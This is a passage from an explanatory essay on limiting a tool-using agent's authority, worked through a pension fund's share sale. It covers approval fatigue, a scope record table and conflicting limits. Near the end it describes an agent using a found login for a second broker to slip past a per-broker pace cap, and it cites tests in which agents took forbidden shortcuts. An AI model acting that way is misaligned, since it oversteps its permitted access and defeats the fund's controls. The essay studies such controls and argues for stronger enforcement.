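Even so, $1.4 billion is about 24 times what the trader meant to sell. An agent that understood the request might have done better than the algorithm by asking whether the desk wanted to sell $444 billion of shares. Under OpenAI's rules, if a user seems to have made a mistake, such as leaving out a "not", the model should lean towards asking before it does anything costly. This habit would be a useful extra check on the agent's principal, but it would be unwise to rely on it in place of a hard limit, since the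 agent might also find an explanation for the strange number and carry on.

### Delay, lost performance and tired reviewers

Asking for approval takes time even when the answer is always yes. If a task has 200 steps and the user needs ten seconds to approve each one, the approvals take 33 minutes of the user's attention. If the user is doing something else and takes five minutes on average to notice each request, the agent spends nearly 17 hours waiting.

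Most users approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approved 93% of prompts, and later put the figure at 97%. In its experiment with a dangerous command, the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty requests.

Those two figures imply that a needless question does more than waste a few seconds. Take an action with a 1% chance of causing $10,000 of damage, so that the expected loss is $100. If a reviewer would catch the mistake 17% of the time, the question is worth $17. If the reviewer has already clicked through fifty harmless requests and now catches only 5%, it is worth $5. The fifty earlier questions have removed $12 of protection from this one, on top of the time they took. (The numbers are only illustrative.)

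OpenAI warns that a scope requiring users to confirm trivial actions repeatedly could teach them to confirm everything automatically. It is probably better for the agent to ask once about the plan and the limits, when people are more willing to object, and then only about actions that are both unusual and hard to undo. The design of the request also matters. Citigroup's trader saw a long list with a button to dismiss it. A window that showed the total value and required the trader to retype it would have been harder to get past by accident.

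Asking less often is not enough by itself, though. Even at the early refusal rate of 17%, more than four in five dangerous commands got through. A principal needs to block the few actions that would be disastrous.

Hard limits have a different drawback in that they sometimes block the right action. A price limit can do this in a lasting crash, and so can a ceiling that the principal sets far too low. Limits can also conflict in ways that nobody notices until the agent is at work. Suppose a program is told to sell a million shares by the close without exceeding 10% of the day's volume. If the market trades 4 million shares that day, the program can sell only 400,000 without breaking the volume limit, so it will fail one instruction or the other. The person who writes the limits should check this arithmetic before the agent starts.

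### A scope record for the share order

The pension fund's instruction, "sell one million shares by the close", left open every choice in the table at the start. Suppose the fund gives the order to a tool-using agent that can trade through one broker. The share price is $50, about 10 million shares are normally traded each day, and the session runs from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m. The first column of the table below uses OpenAI's field names where they exist.

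| Field | Entry | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Sell 1,000,000 shares of the named company from account A, oldest purchases first | The broker's system checks the share, the account and the total; an audit checks the rest |
| allowed_tools | The broker's order system, for selling this share only; the market data the fund already pays for; messages to the manager | The permissions on the agent's login |
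| latest_time | 4:00 p.m. today, when all permissions end | The broker's system, which cancels waiting orders |
| max_cost | $10,000 in broker's fees, and no other purchases | The broker's system; the agent has no other means of payment |
| tool_constraints | No more than 5,000 shares in any minute; no sale below $46 | The broker's system |
| additional_details: risk | At least half the shares sold by 12:45 p.m., if the limits allow | An automatic alert to the manager |
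| additional_details: helpers | The broker's execution algorithm only, under the same limits | The permissions on the agent's login |
| additional_details: asking | Ask if the price falls below $47.50, if the limits make the goal unreachable, or if a system refuses a request; keep selling within the limits while waiting | An alert for the price; otherwise the agent |
| additional_details: stopping | On a stop order from the manager or deputy, place no new orders and cancel those waiting | The broker's system, which both people can reach directly |
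| additional_details: failure | If the goal and a limit conflict, keep to the limit, leave the remaining shares unsold and report the number | The agent |

The agent still chooses the pace from minute to minute, the exchange, and the type and price of each order above $46. On an ordinary day, it asks the manager no questions. Selling evenly over the 390 minutes would take about 2,560 shares a minute. The cap allows roughly twice that, so the agent can finish in 200 minutes. The cap is a number of shares rather than a percentage of volume because a percentage let the program in the Flash Crash sell faster as volume rose. The entry on risk is a rough substitute for λ, which few managers could state.

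At 1:00 p.m. the agent has sold 550,000 shares and has 450,000 left when the manager writes that the sale must finish by 2:00. At the cap of 5,000 shares a minute, the agent can sell only 300,000 in that hour. The manager changed only the deadline, and nothing in the message shows that the manager had thought about the other fields, so the agent has no clear basis for inferring a higher cap from the more urgent deadline.

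So the agent asks, and it can make the question easy to answer by offering three choices. The manager can raise the cap to 7,500 shares a minute, accept a finish at 2:30, or leave 150,000 shares unsold. Meanwhile the agent sells at 5,000 a minute, which is compatible with all three. But if the manager takes ten minutes to reply, the agent will have 400,000 shares left and fifty minutes to sell them, so it would need a cap of 8,000 to finish on time.

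If the message had instead extended the deadline to tomorrow, the agent would need a new record, because today's permissions end at 4:00. A message from another program, or an email from someone the agent could not identify, would not authorize any changes.

The agent has been told to sell a million shares, but account A held only 900,000. When that account is nearly empty, the broker's system refuses an order. The other 100,000 shares are in account B, which the agent can see but not sell from. The record names only account A, and the fund may hold the shares in account B for different people, although the instruction to sell a million seems to imply permission to use them.

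The agent should ask, sell whatever is left in account A, and stop at 900,000 if nobody replies. The share price typically moves 95 cents a day, so holding 100,000 shares overnight exposes the fund to a gain or loss of around $95,000. That exposure is a real cost of a mistake in the record. The agent could have found the mistake before the market opened by comparing each entry with what the accounts contained. This dry run involves no discretion, and the fund should require it.

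**A tempting shortcut.** On another day, the price is below $46 for part of the afternoon, so the agent can't sell. The price recovers, but at 3:40 p.m. the agent has 200,000 shares left and time to sell only 100,000. It finds a shared file with login details for a second broker that the fund sometimes uses. If it sold 5,000 shares a minute through each broker, it would finish at exactly 4:00.

The record forbids this in three places, since the second broker is not an allowed tool, the combined pace is over the cap, and the agent must leave shares unsold when selling them would break a limit. But the barriers would not stop it, because each broker checks only the orders it receives and would see a pace within the limit. Only the agent's own compliance would prevent it, and compliance has been weakest in this kind of situation. In the tests by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues, an approved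 way to report the obstacle made forbidden shortcuts rarer but did not eliminate them, so the record's last entry should help but can't be the only protection.

The fund can fix this by denying the agent access to the second broker's login, or by sending every order through the fund's own system, which counts sales across all brokers. The need for either fix would be easy to miss, because the "What enforces it" column looks complete until someone asks what else the agent could use.
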